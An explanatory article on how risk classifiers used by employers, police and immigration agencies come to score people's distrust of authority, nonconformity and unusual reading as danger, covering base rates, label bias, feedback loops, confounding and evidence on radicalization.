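# How AI risk classifiers mistake independent thinking for danger

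## What does it mean for a risk classifier to penalize autonomy?

A risk classifier takes facts about a person or a text and returns a risk score, a number for how likely harm is. Social media companies use risk classifiers to find abusive posts, police forces to find violent extremists, and employers to find staff who might steal data. AI companies use them on the people who talk to their products. Some of the facts are about harmful conduct, such as a threat or a stolen file. Others are about autonomy, which here means a person's independence of thought and conduct, not the autonomy of AI systems. A classifier penalizes autonomy when a sign of independence raises the score with harmful conduct held equal.

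Two network administrators at a fictional electricity company have the same access rights, log in at the same hours, and have never copied a file without permission. In the evenings, one comments under videos of a demonstration that the police lied about what happened there, while the other comments on football. The company runs a tool over its employees' public posts, which scores the critic of the police 74 out of 100 and the football fan 31. Anyone above 70 is referred to a security officer, so only the critic is interviewed. The idea behind the tool is real. In *Proactive Insider Threat Detection Through Social Media*, Kandias, Stavrou and colleagues trained a classifier on YouTube comments to identify users with a negative attitude to the police, which they considered a common trait of malicious insiders.

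### The parts of a classifier

A risk classifier's features are the facts it takes as input. Microsoft sells employers a product called Purview Insider Risk Management, which looks for insider threats, meaning harm by people who have legitimate access. Its features include copying company data to a personal cloud account and "failure to take criticism", which it picks up from an employee's messages. Copying the data is close to being the harm itself, while taking criticism badly is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, in this case the likelihood that the employee will do damage later.

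A label is the recorded answer, harmful or harmless, that a classifier learns from and its builders test it against. Confirmed sabotage is rare, and a company may have no recorded case at all. Suppose the electricity company's supplier instead paid someone to label several hundred comments as hostile to the police or not. Those labels could train a tool that does very well at detecting hostility to the police, but its test results wouldn't show whether it can detect sabotage, because the data included no saboteurs.

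In training, a program adjusts the weight on each feature until the output fits the labels as closely as it can. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the score is

$p = 1/(1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)})$

where each $x$ is a feature, each $w$ is its weight, and $b$ is a starting value. Let one $x$ be 1 for people who have criticized the police and 0 for everyone else. Its weight $w$ then multiplies the odds by $e^w$. The odds behind the football fan's 31 are about 0.45 to 1, and the odds behind the critic's 74 are about 2.85 to 1. A weight of 1.85 on that single feature produces the whole gap.

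The threshold is the score above which a classifier triggers a response. Microsoft customers can set their own cutoffs for each indicator, for example 10, 20 and 30 events a day for a low, medium and high effect on the score. Microsoft also recommends values based on the organization's previous ten days of activity, so that the customer gets neither too few alerts nor too many. This is a sensible way to plan a security team's day, but it makes the cutoff depend on how unusual an employee is and how many alerts the team can read, neither of which is evidence of harm.

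In the last step, an investigator reads the alert and either opens a case or drops it. Microsoft's product hides users' names by default and doesn't score anyone until a triggering event occurs, such as a recorded termination date, though a customer can also choose a scan of employees' messages as the trigger. If a case ends in a finding that the employee broke policy, that employee's later scores go up.

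### Checklists, trained models, anomaly detectors and language models

Not every risk classifier has all of these parts. A hand-made checklist needs no labels or training because someone writes down the warning signs and how much each one counts. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang use to communicate with the region's mass surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Much of the system appeared to run on if-then rules, such as one that called for an investigation when someone drove a car registered to another person. When a checklist penalizes autonomy, someone wrote that penalty into it, and anyone who obtains the list can see it.

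A trained model learns its weights from labels, so it can contain a penalty that nobody chose, although people still choose the features. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider-threat research, describes a proposal by Greitzer and colleagues that fed the same 12 behavioral and psychosocial indicators into a Bayesian network (a web of linked probabilities), a linear regression (a weighted sum) and an artificial neural network. Any of the three methods can push the weight of a useless indicator toward zero if the labels are good, but all three learn the same mistake from poor labels, and that mistake is harder to find in the more complex models.

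Anomaly detection uses no examples of harm. The tool records a usual pattern and flags departures from it, so it measures nonconformity. How bad this is depends on what the pattern describes. Microsoft compares how much data each employee moves out of the company over 30 days with the amounts for colleagues in similar jobs and for the whole organization, so a salesperson who emails customers all day doesn't necessarily stand out. The Xinjiang police system flagged households whose electricity use was unusual.

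When the classifier is a language model, the operator writes a policy in ordinary prose, and the model applies it to each text. The operator needs labeled examples only to check the results. The model interprets vague wording based on its earlier training, so a rule against "hostility to institutions" may flag the administrator's comment about the police, while a rule against "threats to damage equipment" should not. Rewriting one sentence of the policy can change everyone's scores at once, so an operator can easily remove a penalty but can just as easily introduce one without anyone noticing.

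### Counting the errors

Suppose the electricity company scores 1,000 employees and then waits several years to see who steals or sabotages anything. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did harm | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did no harm | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Specificity and the false positive rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here only 16 of 114, or 14%.

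It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The supplier can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10% even though about six in every seven flagged employees are harmless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls further as the base rate, the share of people who do the harm, gets smaller. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this tool is right about 90% of the time, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time.

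The wrong flags also hurt the employer. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 sources and named excessive alerts as one of the gaps in current practice, since they may hide the signs that matter. In the table, the security officer has to find 16 real cases among 98 false ones.

These measures can reveal a penalty on a viewpoint only if someone splits the counts by viewpoint. Suppose that 140 of the 980 harmless employees have criticized the police online, and that the tool flags 56 of them and 42 of the other 840. The false positive rate is then 40% for the critics and 5% for everyone else, a difference hidden by the overall rate of 10%. A viewpoint-based false positive is a harmless case that the tool flags because of an opinion, when it would pass an equivalent case with another opinion. At the 5% rate, the tool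 would have flagged seven of the critics anyway, so their opinion accounts for about 49 of the 56 flags, provided that the critics resemble their colleagues in everything else.

### Three traits that serve as inputs

Autonomy is too broad to track across a dozen systems. Nonconformity, unusual reading, and distrust of authority are narrower traits and easier to track.

Police surveillance in Xinjiang treats nonconformity almost openly as a sign of risk. Human Rights Watch found that the police app treated "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious, and that the wider system flagged people who used more electricity than normal. The platform singles out 36 types of people for data collection, including people who have stopped using smartphones (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Some office software looks for milder signs of the same kind. Microsoft offers to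 detect workplace stressors that include an "inability to work or communicate with a team or group", which it lists with bullying and violent threats.

Some risk systems track what people read online and what software they use. When police in Xinjiang question someone who has stayed abroad too long, the app gives them a menu for recording whether the person's phone has "harmful URLs", a VPN (a tool that hides a user's internet traffic), or software "that few people use". Microsoft's browsing indicators cover visits to sites associated with malware, pornography and violence, among others. An employer has good reasons to block malware, but a visit to a site about violence is much harder to interpret, because a historian, a worried parent and a would-be attacker may all open the same page.

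US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses distrust of authority as an input to its monitoring. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reported that the agency sought contractors to sort social media posts into positive, neutral and negative and regularly report the "total number of negative references to ICE". Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, reported that ICE has since authorized contractors to monitor public posts in real time, under a May 2025 document that includes the same sorting. Employers look for similar distrust of themselves. The signs of an intentional insider that Gelman and colleagues collected from the literature include feelings of resentment toward the organization.

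### When is a flag a mistake?

Whether it is wrong to give the critic of the police a higher risk score depends on a fact about the world and on the operator's goal. People often confuse three different situations.

The trait may have no link to harm. If critics of the police sabotage electricity companies exactly as often as football fans do, the feature only adds noise. The company could delete it and catch just as many saboteurs without interviewing the critics.

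The link may also be real but weak. Suppose that 4 of the 20 employees who did harm were critics of the police, and that another 140 critics were harmless. Then 4 in 144 critics did harm, or 2.8%, against 16 in 856, or 1.9%, of everyone else. A program trained on actual sabotage would be right to give criticism of the police some weight. The odds of harm are 1.5 times as high for a critic, so if the two administrators differ in nothing else, the evidence would raise a score of 31 to about 40. The company's tool raised it to 74. And 140 of the 144 critics are still harmless. In practice, a company that found four critics among the 20 could not tell a weak link from none, since chance alone would put about three there. Lists of warning signs seldom include the rates of harm among people with and without each sign. Gelman and colleagues list heightened intelligence and a calm demeanor as signs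 of an insider who waits for an opportunity, but these traits must also describe many excellent employees.

The remaining possibility is that the operator wants to find dissenters. Whatever the tool's official purpose, it is then predicting dissent, and the operator would count a flag on a peaceful critic as a true positive. Improving the tool's accuracy would make it worse for the people it scores. Human Rights Watch came to roughly this view of Xinjiang. Chinese authorities justify the system there as a defense against terrorism, but many or most of the behaviors it singles out have no clear relationship to terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorist violence was not a central goal. This conclusion is an inference from the system's app, because the workings of the central system remained largely unknown, but the list of inputs supports it well.

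It is harder to tell whether the ICE program penalizes autonomy. Its stated purpose is to protect staff and buildings, and The Intercept found that contractors were to look for real warning signs, such as posts depicting weapons, along with a vaguer "proclivity for violence". The count of negative references appears in the same contract documents. It could be a background statistic or how critics come to an investigator's attention.

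Maxwell recounts that in June 2026 two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning over a post that named the agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later alleged that Gonyea had published the agent's home address. She denies it, has reportedly faced no charge, and has filed a public records request for the evidence. Whether the warning responded to a safety risk or to a post that identified a public official depends on whether she published the address.

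Outsiders can rarely answer such questions because they can't see the labels or the threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union had to sue to get documents about an earlier ICE system that searched social media for "derogatory" information. ACLU lawyer Patrick Toomey told 404 Media that the department needs to explain how its systems identify people as risks and what happens to the people they flag.

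## How does a harmless trait come to raise a risk score?

A classifier can penalize critics of the police even if nobody at the company or its supplier dislikes those critics. The cause may be the choice of whom to study, labels that depend on who gets reported, a third factor such as age or place, a method that treats rare behavior as risky, or a definition of harm that already includes the trait. One tool may have several of these problems. Each has to be checked for separately, because better labels fix only some of them.

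### Studying only people who did harm

To make a list of warning signs, researchers usually collect records of attackers or saboteurs, note traits that many of them shared, and propose those traits as indicators. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) reviewed such work on insider attacks for the US Department of Defense. It found that much of the work consisted of individual case studies, and that the psychological data were often retrospective. Extremism research is similarly limited. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) cites a systematic review that found 50 empirical articles on factors associated with violent extremism but only six studies with a control group.

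Without a control group, a researcher learns how many attackers have a trait but not how many harmless people have it. A risk score needs the reverse probability, that someone with the trait is an attacker. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let $A$ stand for being a future attacker, $N$ for not being one, and $T$ for having the trait. The share of the population that is both an attacker and a holder of the trait can be written in two ways, and so can the share that is harmless and holds it:

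$P(A \mid T)\,P(T) = P(T \mid A)\,P(A)$

$P(N \mid T)\,P(T) = P(T \mid N)\,P(N)$

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels $P(T)$ and leaves the rule in its odds form:

$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(N \mid T)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid N)}$

The odds that someone with the trait is an attacker equal the odds for a randomly chosen person multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the trait's frequency among attackers divided by its frequency among everyone else. Case files provide only the frequency among attackers.

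Suppose 10 people in a city of 1,000,000 will carry out an attack, and 60% of the attackers distrust the government, compared with 20% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 3, so distrust triples the odds that a person is an attacker, from about 1 to 100,000 to only about 1 to 33,000. The people who distrust the government include six attackers and about 200,000 harmless people.

If nobody had measured the 20%, the true figure could be 60%, which would make the trait useless, or 80%, which would make distrustful people less likely than others to attack. When Clemmow and colleagues compared records of 125 lone-actor terrorists with a survey of 2,108 ordinary people, two real indicators, broken promises and disrespect, were more common among the ordinary people. Part of that difference may come from the method, since the survey asked people directly, while the terrorists' records came from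 court documents and news reports, which seldom mention a broken promise.

Even a much better indicator, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would produce mostly false alarms in the city. It would flag 9 of the 10 attackers and 1% of the 999,990 harmless people, so the police would get 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

These false alarms may be worth accepting because, as Baweja and colleagues point out, detecting even one attack beforehand is a significant outcome, and a missed attacker may cost more than the screening. This argument is reasonable if a false alarm leads someone to take a second look at a file, but much less so if it leads to a lost job. The operator can also reduce the share of false alarms by screening a smaller group in which attackers are more common. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are attackers, the same tool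 gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with applicants for the most sensitive positions rather than screening everyone, although this raises precision only if attackers are more common among those applicants.

A single accuracy figure can hide these errors. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) is a synthetic benchmark for language models that look for insider threats. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, for their verdicts. But DeepSeek had a baseline false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

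### Labels that depend on who gets reported

Labeling everyone, including harmless people, supplies the missing control group, but it doesn't help if the labels are wrong more often for people with the trait. This problem is called label bias. For example, a manager may overlook a late-night file transfer by a friendly employee but report the same transfer by someone who questions every instruction.

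A hypothetical employer has 20,000 distrustful and 80,000 trusting employees. In each group, 0.1% do real harm, and the employer records every case. It also wrongly labels 1% of the harmless distrustful employees and 0.2% of the harmless trusting ones as harmful.

| | Distrustful | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Did harm, labeled harmful | 20 | 80 |
| Did no harm, labeled harmful | about 200 | about 160 |
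| Recorded rate of harm | about 1.1% | about 0.3% |
| True rate of harm | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model trained on these labels will rate distrustful people as about 3.7 times as likely as others to do harm, when the true ratio is 1. This happens even though the employer labels 99% of harmless distrustful people correctly, because real harm is so rare that false labels of harm outnumber true ones by 360 to 100.

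If $t$ is the true rate of harm and $e$ is the share of harmless people whom the employer wrongly labels, the recorded rate is $t + (1-t)e$. If harm were a hundred times as common, at 10%, the recorded rates would be 10.9% and about 10.2%, and the learned ratio would be only 1.07. As harm gets rarer, the ratio approaches 5, the ratio of the two error rates. Reporting habits can therefore produce almost all of the learned ratio when the predicted event is as rare as sabotage or terrorism, even though they barely affect it when the event is common.

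The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which the builders train the tool on part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. Here the held-out data has the same faulty labels, so a tool that gives distrustful employees a risk of 1.1% and trusting ones 0.3% will match it almost perfectly, while one that correctly gives everyone 0.1% will seem to understate the risk from distrustful employees by a factor of 11. If the employer flagged all 20,000 distrustful employees, the tool would appear to catch 48% of the harmful cases. It would actually catch 20%, the same share the employer could expect from picking 20,000 names at random.

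*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the biased ruler effect and measures it on programs that outline objects in pictures. The researchers introduced errors into the outlines for one group of images and kept the correct outlines for comparison. In one condition, the performance gap between groups was 8.28 when measured against the altered outlines, but 1.65 against the correct ones. Another kind of error made the gap look smaller than it was. An engineer who tried to close the measured gap could therefore widen the real one.

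Label errors do the most damage to a group that the model can recognize. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this with a classifier of breast density in mammograms. When label errors affected a small group of images that the model could tell apart, sensitivity fell for that group even if the researchers set the threshold using clean labels. When the model couldn't tell the groups apart, a threshold based on clean labels restored near-normal performance for all of them. The errors in this experiment led to missed cases rather than false alarms, but the finding suggests that distrustful people are especially exposed to label errors, because a text classifier can easily recognize distrust from their words.

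A well-known example of a misleading label comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used program that selected patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Here the label harmed a group by making its scores too low, but the same mechanism can make a harmless trait raise a risk score.

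The program would have passed a test against its own labels. As Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, its predictions matched costs about equally well across racial groups, so an audit that looked only at costs could not find the error. They examined synthetic data from the original study, with the score converted into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no error overall, but when they sorted patients into sets with similar medical features, the score understated illness for about a third of the records and overstated it for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the third that it understated, and that third also contained a further racial gap. Finding these errors required a separate measure of health, and an employer that wants to check its labels for sabotage seldom has anything comparable.

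### When flags produce the next labels

A tool's errors can grow if people use its flags to decide where to look for harm, then use what they find there as the next set of labels.

In another version of the electricity company example, one employee in ten has broken a minor rule, such as sending a work file home, both among the 144 critics of the police and among the 856 other employees. The tool flags critics more often, so the security officer reads the messages of 100 critics and 20 others, and finds breaches by 10 critics and 2 others. If the company then labels everyone whose messages nobody read as harmless, its new labels show breaches by 6.9% of critics and 0.2% of the others, a ratio of about 30. If it had divided by the number of people it checked in each group, both rates would have been 10%.

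Researchers analyzed this problem in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. One such program, PredPol, borrowed its mathematics from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Seismologists detect earthquakes wherever they happen because "you have seismographs everywhere", as Haskins observes in a remark quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Police, however, find most unreported crimes only where they patrol. In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, using public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The program kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions drifted far from the estimated crime rate.

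*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved why this happens, using an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for recorded crimes in another. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that color. When both areas have the same crime rate, the system doesn't reliably settle on an even split of patrols. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in one area to nearly all in the other. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the area with the 11% rate.

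Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they come in whether or not an officer is present. Under the formula Ensign and colleagues derived, if residents' reports and officers' discoveries get equal weight, 53.6% of patrols go to the area with the 11% crime rate, close to its fair share of 52.4%. If residents' reports get only a tenth of the weight, the share rises to 62%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how much evidence arrives independently of the flags. For insider threats or extremism, much of the evidence may come from investigations that the flags started.

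*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with ordinary hot spots policing, in which police go where recorded crime has been densest. Both methods had feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol was more accurate in most scenarios and usually treated Black and White neighborhoods more equally, but its inequality between individual neighborhoods grew in every scenario. Its bias shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but mostly toward White neighborhoods when it used all recorded crimes. A feedback loop therefore doesn't need a sophisticated algorithm, and nobody can tell which group it will hurt without looking at the data.

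Outside reports also contain bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of crime in Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models that used only victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. They also describe a field trial by Brantingham and colleagues that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. This is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the trial did not measure the effects of long-term use.

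A feedback loop can also make bias harder to detect. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items get feedback from users, which amplifies bias when it enters the training data and hides bias when it enters the test data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a speech recognition product that understands them poorly, so the next version is trained on even less of their speech. Similarly, if harmless critics stop posting because of surveillance, a risk classifier could have fewer examples of harmless criticism to learn from.

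### Differences in age, sex and place

Even with perfect labels and no loop, a trait can be more common among offenders because of confounding, which occurs when the trait and the offense are both associated with a third factor. In the data that Clemmow and colleagues compared, 97.6% of the terrorists were men, but only 45.1% of the survey respondents were. If 30% of men and 10% of women had a trait with no link to terrorism in either sex, it would turn up in 29.5% of the terrorists and 19.0% of the survey sample, a likelihood ratio of 1.55. Among men alone, the ratio would be 1.

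Differences in country can have the same effect. Almost half of the terrorists were US citizens, while 28.4% of the survey respondents lived in the United States, so any habit more common in America than in Europe would look a little like a sign of terrorism. The terrorists were also about three and a half years older on average.

A classifier doesn't need a causal link to use such a trait. If its inputs leave out sex, it can use the trait as a clue to sex, and its predictions may even improve slightly. But this harms women with the trait, whose scores go up because they resemble men in one respect.

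In text, the confounder is often the subject matter. Hate speech frequently mentions the groups it attacks. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), classifiers therefore learn to treat mentions of those groups as a sign of toxicity and penalize neutral and even anti-racist posts. A classifier trained on threats against police officers could similarly learn to treat the word "police" as a sign of a threat.

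Researchers call these spurious correlations, but they define them differently. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from the data and looks for any attribute $a$ and label $y$ such that

$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$

which means that the label is more or less frequent than usual when the attribute is present. It then tests which of these attributes the trained classifier actually relies on, since a model may ignore a pattern in its data. The inequality is also true of real warning signs, such as an explicit threat. Someone still has to decide which attributes should count, and for a trait such as distrust that is the very thing in dispute.

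### Treating rare behavior as risky

Anomaly detection uses no labels, so label bias can't affect it, but rarity alone can raise a score. A simple anomaly score adds up $-\log_2 f$ over a person's habits, where $f$ is the share of people who have each habit, and the formula has no term for harm. Reading a website that half the staff read adds 1 point, while reading one that only 1 in 1,000 read adds about 10.

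In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) describe anomaly detection as resting on a hope that "outlierness reflects riskiness". They simulated two groups and gradually shrank one of them. As it shrank, its members' anomaly scores rose and the detector flagged them more often. They were concerned about race, sex and age, but the same should happen to any small group with distinctive habits, including people who read obscure political theory. An anomaly detector can also start a feedback loop, because investigators often check the people it flags and record the results as labels for a later classifier.

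*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested four detectors on simulated people. It began with 1,000 people in each of two groups and the same share of truly risky individuals in both, then changed one group at a time, for instance by removing members or making their measurements more variable. All four detectors, including one designed to be fair, had fairness failures, although they were vulnerable to different changes. The same failures can occur without errors in the data if a group is naturally smaller or more varied, and people who think for themselves may well vary more than people who follow a common routine.

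One of the four, an isolation forest, repeatedly picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value, then counts how many cuts it takes to separate each person from everyone else. Someone with few similar colleagues is separated quickly and gets a high score. Some detectors also miss offenders who resemble one another, because similar outliers can make each other look less unusual. For example, ten employees who steal data in the same way might look more normal than one who reads unusual books.

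Ding and colleagues define a fair detector as one that flags people only for features that reflect real risk, regardless of their group or irrelevant habits. A detector without labels has no way to identify those features, so the person who sets it up has to choose them. Each reading habit or social contact they include gives a harmless eccentric another way to stand out.

### Definitions of harm that include the trait

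The last route involves no mistake in the data. Suppose that 1% of distrustful and 1% of trusting employees steal from the company, and that 20% of the distrustful and 2% of the trusting have openly refused an instruction from a manager. A supplier trains a tool to predict "misconduct", defined as either act. If theft and refusal are independent within each group, the misconduct rates are 20.8% and 3.0%. The tool will correctly learn that distrustful employees are about seven times as likely to commit misconduct, even though they are no more likely to steal.

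Research on insider threats has a similar overlap. Baweja and colleagues report evidence that three personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) predict misconduct, which they say includes drug abuse, bullying, serious crime and "anti-authority behavior". They also say that narcissistic people believe they are above the rules. To the extent that defiance counts toward both the personality score and the misconduct, the two will be correlated even if defiant people do no other damage. The tool built by Kandias and colleagues goes further, since it was trained to detect the negative attitude to the police itself.

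Relabeling the cases more carefully would not fix this, because the labels are correct under the definition. The supplier would have to predict theft and refusal separately. Some employers have good reason to care about refusal itself. The Department of Defense considers "unwillingness to comply with rules" when it certifies people to work with nuclear weapons, and a technician who ignores procedure there is dangerous even without meaning harm. But the score is misleading when someone reads it as a probability of theft or violence.

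### Why deleting the feature may not help

Deleting the trait from the inputs often fails to solve these five problems because other features carry the same information, which researchers call redundant encoding. Shekhar and colleagues note that a detector that isn't given a person's race can still discriminate through the zip code.

If the employer with the biased labels removes distrust from its data, the tool still records who visits a certain news site, which 80% of the distrustful employees and 10% of the trusting ones read. The recorded rate of harm is 0.83% among the site's 24,000 readers and 0.34% among everyone else, so the tool learns to score readers about 2.4 times as high, although the true rate is 0.1% in both groups. Removing distrust reduces the penalty on it, which was a ratio of 3.7, but also extends the penalty to the 8,000 trusting employees who read the site. With a few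 more features like this, the tool could identify the distrustful employees almost as well as before.

Deleting an input can still be the right choice, even for an employer that cares only about accuracy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) argues that, contrary to common belief, more data can make predictions worse. In its example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record where there are more police. A model that includes the neighborhood will predict arrests better but may predict crime worse. The same reasoning applies to two employees with two complaints each, if colleagues are quicker to complain about the distrustful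 one.

Their proof applies to a model in which the feature has a linear effect. They showed that deleting the feature improves predictions of real behavior when, among people who are alike in the other inputs, the feature is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded label and with the behavior. In their simulations, this happened when neighborhood had little direct effect on crime. They also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, with real rearrests as the recorded label, but had to simulate the crimes because nobody has a complete record of who offends. An employer has the same difficulty. It can compute how distrust is related to complaints from its own files, but to learn how distrust is related to harm, it would need to know about unreported harm.

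## Do distrust, nonconformity and unusual reading predict violence?

Researchers who study political violence can partly get around the problem of unreported harm, because attacks usually become public and some people admit in anonymous surveys to lesser acts, such as throwing stones at the police during a demonstration. They have found a weak link between distrust of authority and violence, and a somewhat stronger link between violence and one kind of reading, extremist material. There is hardly any direct evidence on nonconformity.

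*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from democratic countries, which contained 206 samples and 1,302 estimates of how closely a trait or experience is associated with radicalization. It separated three outcomes: radical attitudes (support for violence in the name of a cause), radical intentions (willingness to take part in it) and radical behavior (actual involvement).

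Each estimate is a correlation, written $r$. It is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 when they move together perfectly in the same or opposite directions. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 3% for a correlation of 0.17. Most factors in the review had correlations below 0.30. Age, education and income were among the weakest, while the strongest tended to be psychological factors and factors that also predict ordinary crime. Previous imprisonment had a correlation of 0.63 with radical behavior, the highest in the review.

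### Distrust of authority

The table gives the estimates of Wolfowicz and colleagues for several forms of distrust, followed by two ordinary predictors of crime for comparison.

| Measure | Radical attitudes | Radical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | −0.17 | no estimate |
| Low respect for law, government and authorities | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Political grievance | 0.15 | no estimate |
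| Legal cynicism | no estimate | no estimate |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | 0.35 |

People who have less trust in institutions such as the police, parliament and the courts are somewhat more likely to support political violence, but the size of this link varies a lot between studies. The average link between trust and support for violence was −0.23 in studies that did not adjust for other factors and −0.07 in studies that did, although the difference might be due to chance (p = 0.074). It was −0.26 in samples concerned with Islamist extremism and only −0.03 in samples with no specific ideology. A company that scores all of its employees or users is closer to the samples with no specific ideology, in which trust was almost unrelated to support for violence.

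Wolfowicz and colleagues define political grievance as opposition to foreign intervention in the Middle East, so their estimate doesn't apply to general discontent, such as thinking the local police lie. They define legal cynicism as the belief that laws are made to be broken, but give no pooled estimate for it.

The evidence on behavior is limited. The figure for low respect for the law comes from two estimates, and the figure for injustice comes from three, which concern injustice to the person rather than to a group. Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart, because 186 of the 206 samples in the review came from studies that measured everything at about the same time. For example, someone arrested at a riot may distrust the police because of the arrest.

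A more recent survey suggests that the most distrustful people and the most violent people are largely different groups. Duindam, Asscher and Lösel (2025), in *Understanding Unrest*, questioned 593 people aged 16 to 26 in the Netherlands during the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic. They recruited some of them at demonstrations against pandemic restrictions and through online groups that shared conspiracy theories. They sorted the respondents by conspiracy beliefs, exposure to conspiracy theories, support for political violence and self-reported violence.

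The most violent group made up 8% of the sample. Its members believed conspiracy theories only slightly more than average and rated the government about as fair as the large, mostly peaceful group did. They saw the police as less legitimate, but they stood out more for aggression and delinquent friends. Another 7%, whom Duindam and colleagues call conspiracists, distrusted both the government and the police the most. On the standardized scale for violence against people, the conspiracists scored 2.7 and the most violent group scored 5.7.

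Both groups had fewer than 50 members, and the sample was not representative. The conspiracists also reported more violence than the peaceful group, so distrust may help predict violence to some extent. But a tool that ranked these young people by distrust would have put the conspiracists above the group that reported the most violence.

Distrust of authority is therefore weakly linked to radical attitudes and probably to radical behavior. The link is weaker than the one for a criminal record, and for trust in institutions it nearly disappears in samples with no specific ideology.

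### The gap between radical opinion and action

Most of this research measures opinions because people who have committed political violence are rare and hard to survey. These opinions include support for terrorism, so they are far more extreme than distrust. Even so, Wolfowicz and colleagues report that less than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. Supporting such violence correlates with taking part in it at 0.30, slightly less than having a criminal history does.

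Some support for violence is common. When Clemmow and colleagues surveyed ordinary people, 12.8% agreed at least partly that it was OK to use violence to achieve their goals. Agreeing with that statement is far less extreme than supporting terrorism, but a classifier that reads short posts may confuse the two.

The 2021 review found that people who had engaged in legal, nonviolent activism were more willing to take part in radical violence, with a correlation of 0.33. This is the evidence least favorable to dissenters, and the correlation is larger than any in the table for distrust and attitudes. However, it rests on two estimates from 1,231 people and measures only stated willingness. The review has no estimate of how activism correlates with actual violence, and it found almost no correlation (0.01) between ordinary political participation and radical attitudes.

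Researchers can compare extremists with one another to find out what separates those who become involved in terrorist violence from those who don't. *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) used data on 206 right-wing and jihadist extremists in Europe and North America, half of whom had helped plan, prepare or carry out terrorist violence. It focused on factors that did not distinguish the two groups. Journals seldom publish such findings, which helps mistaken explanations survive and may keep useless warning signs on official lists.

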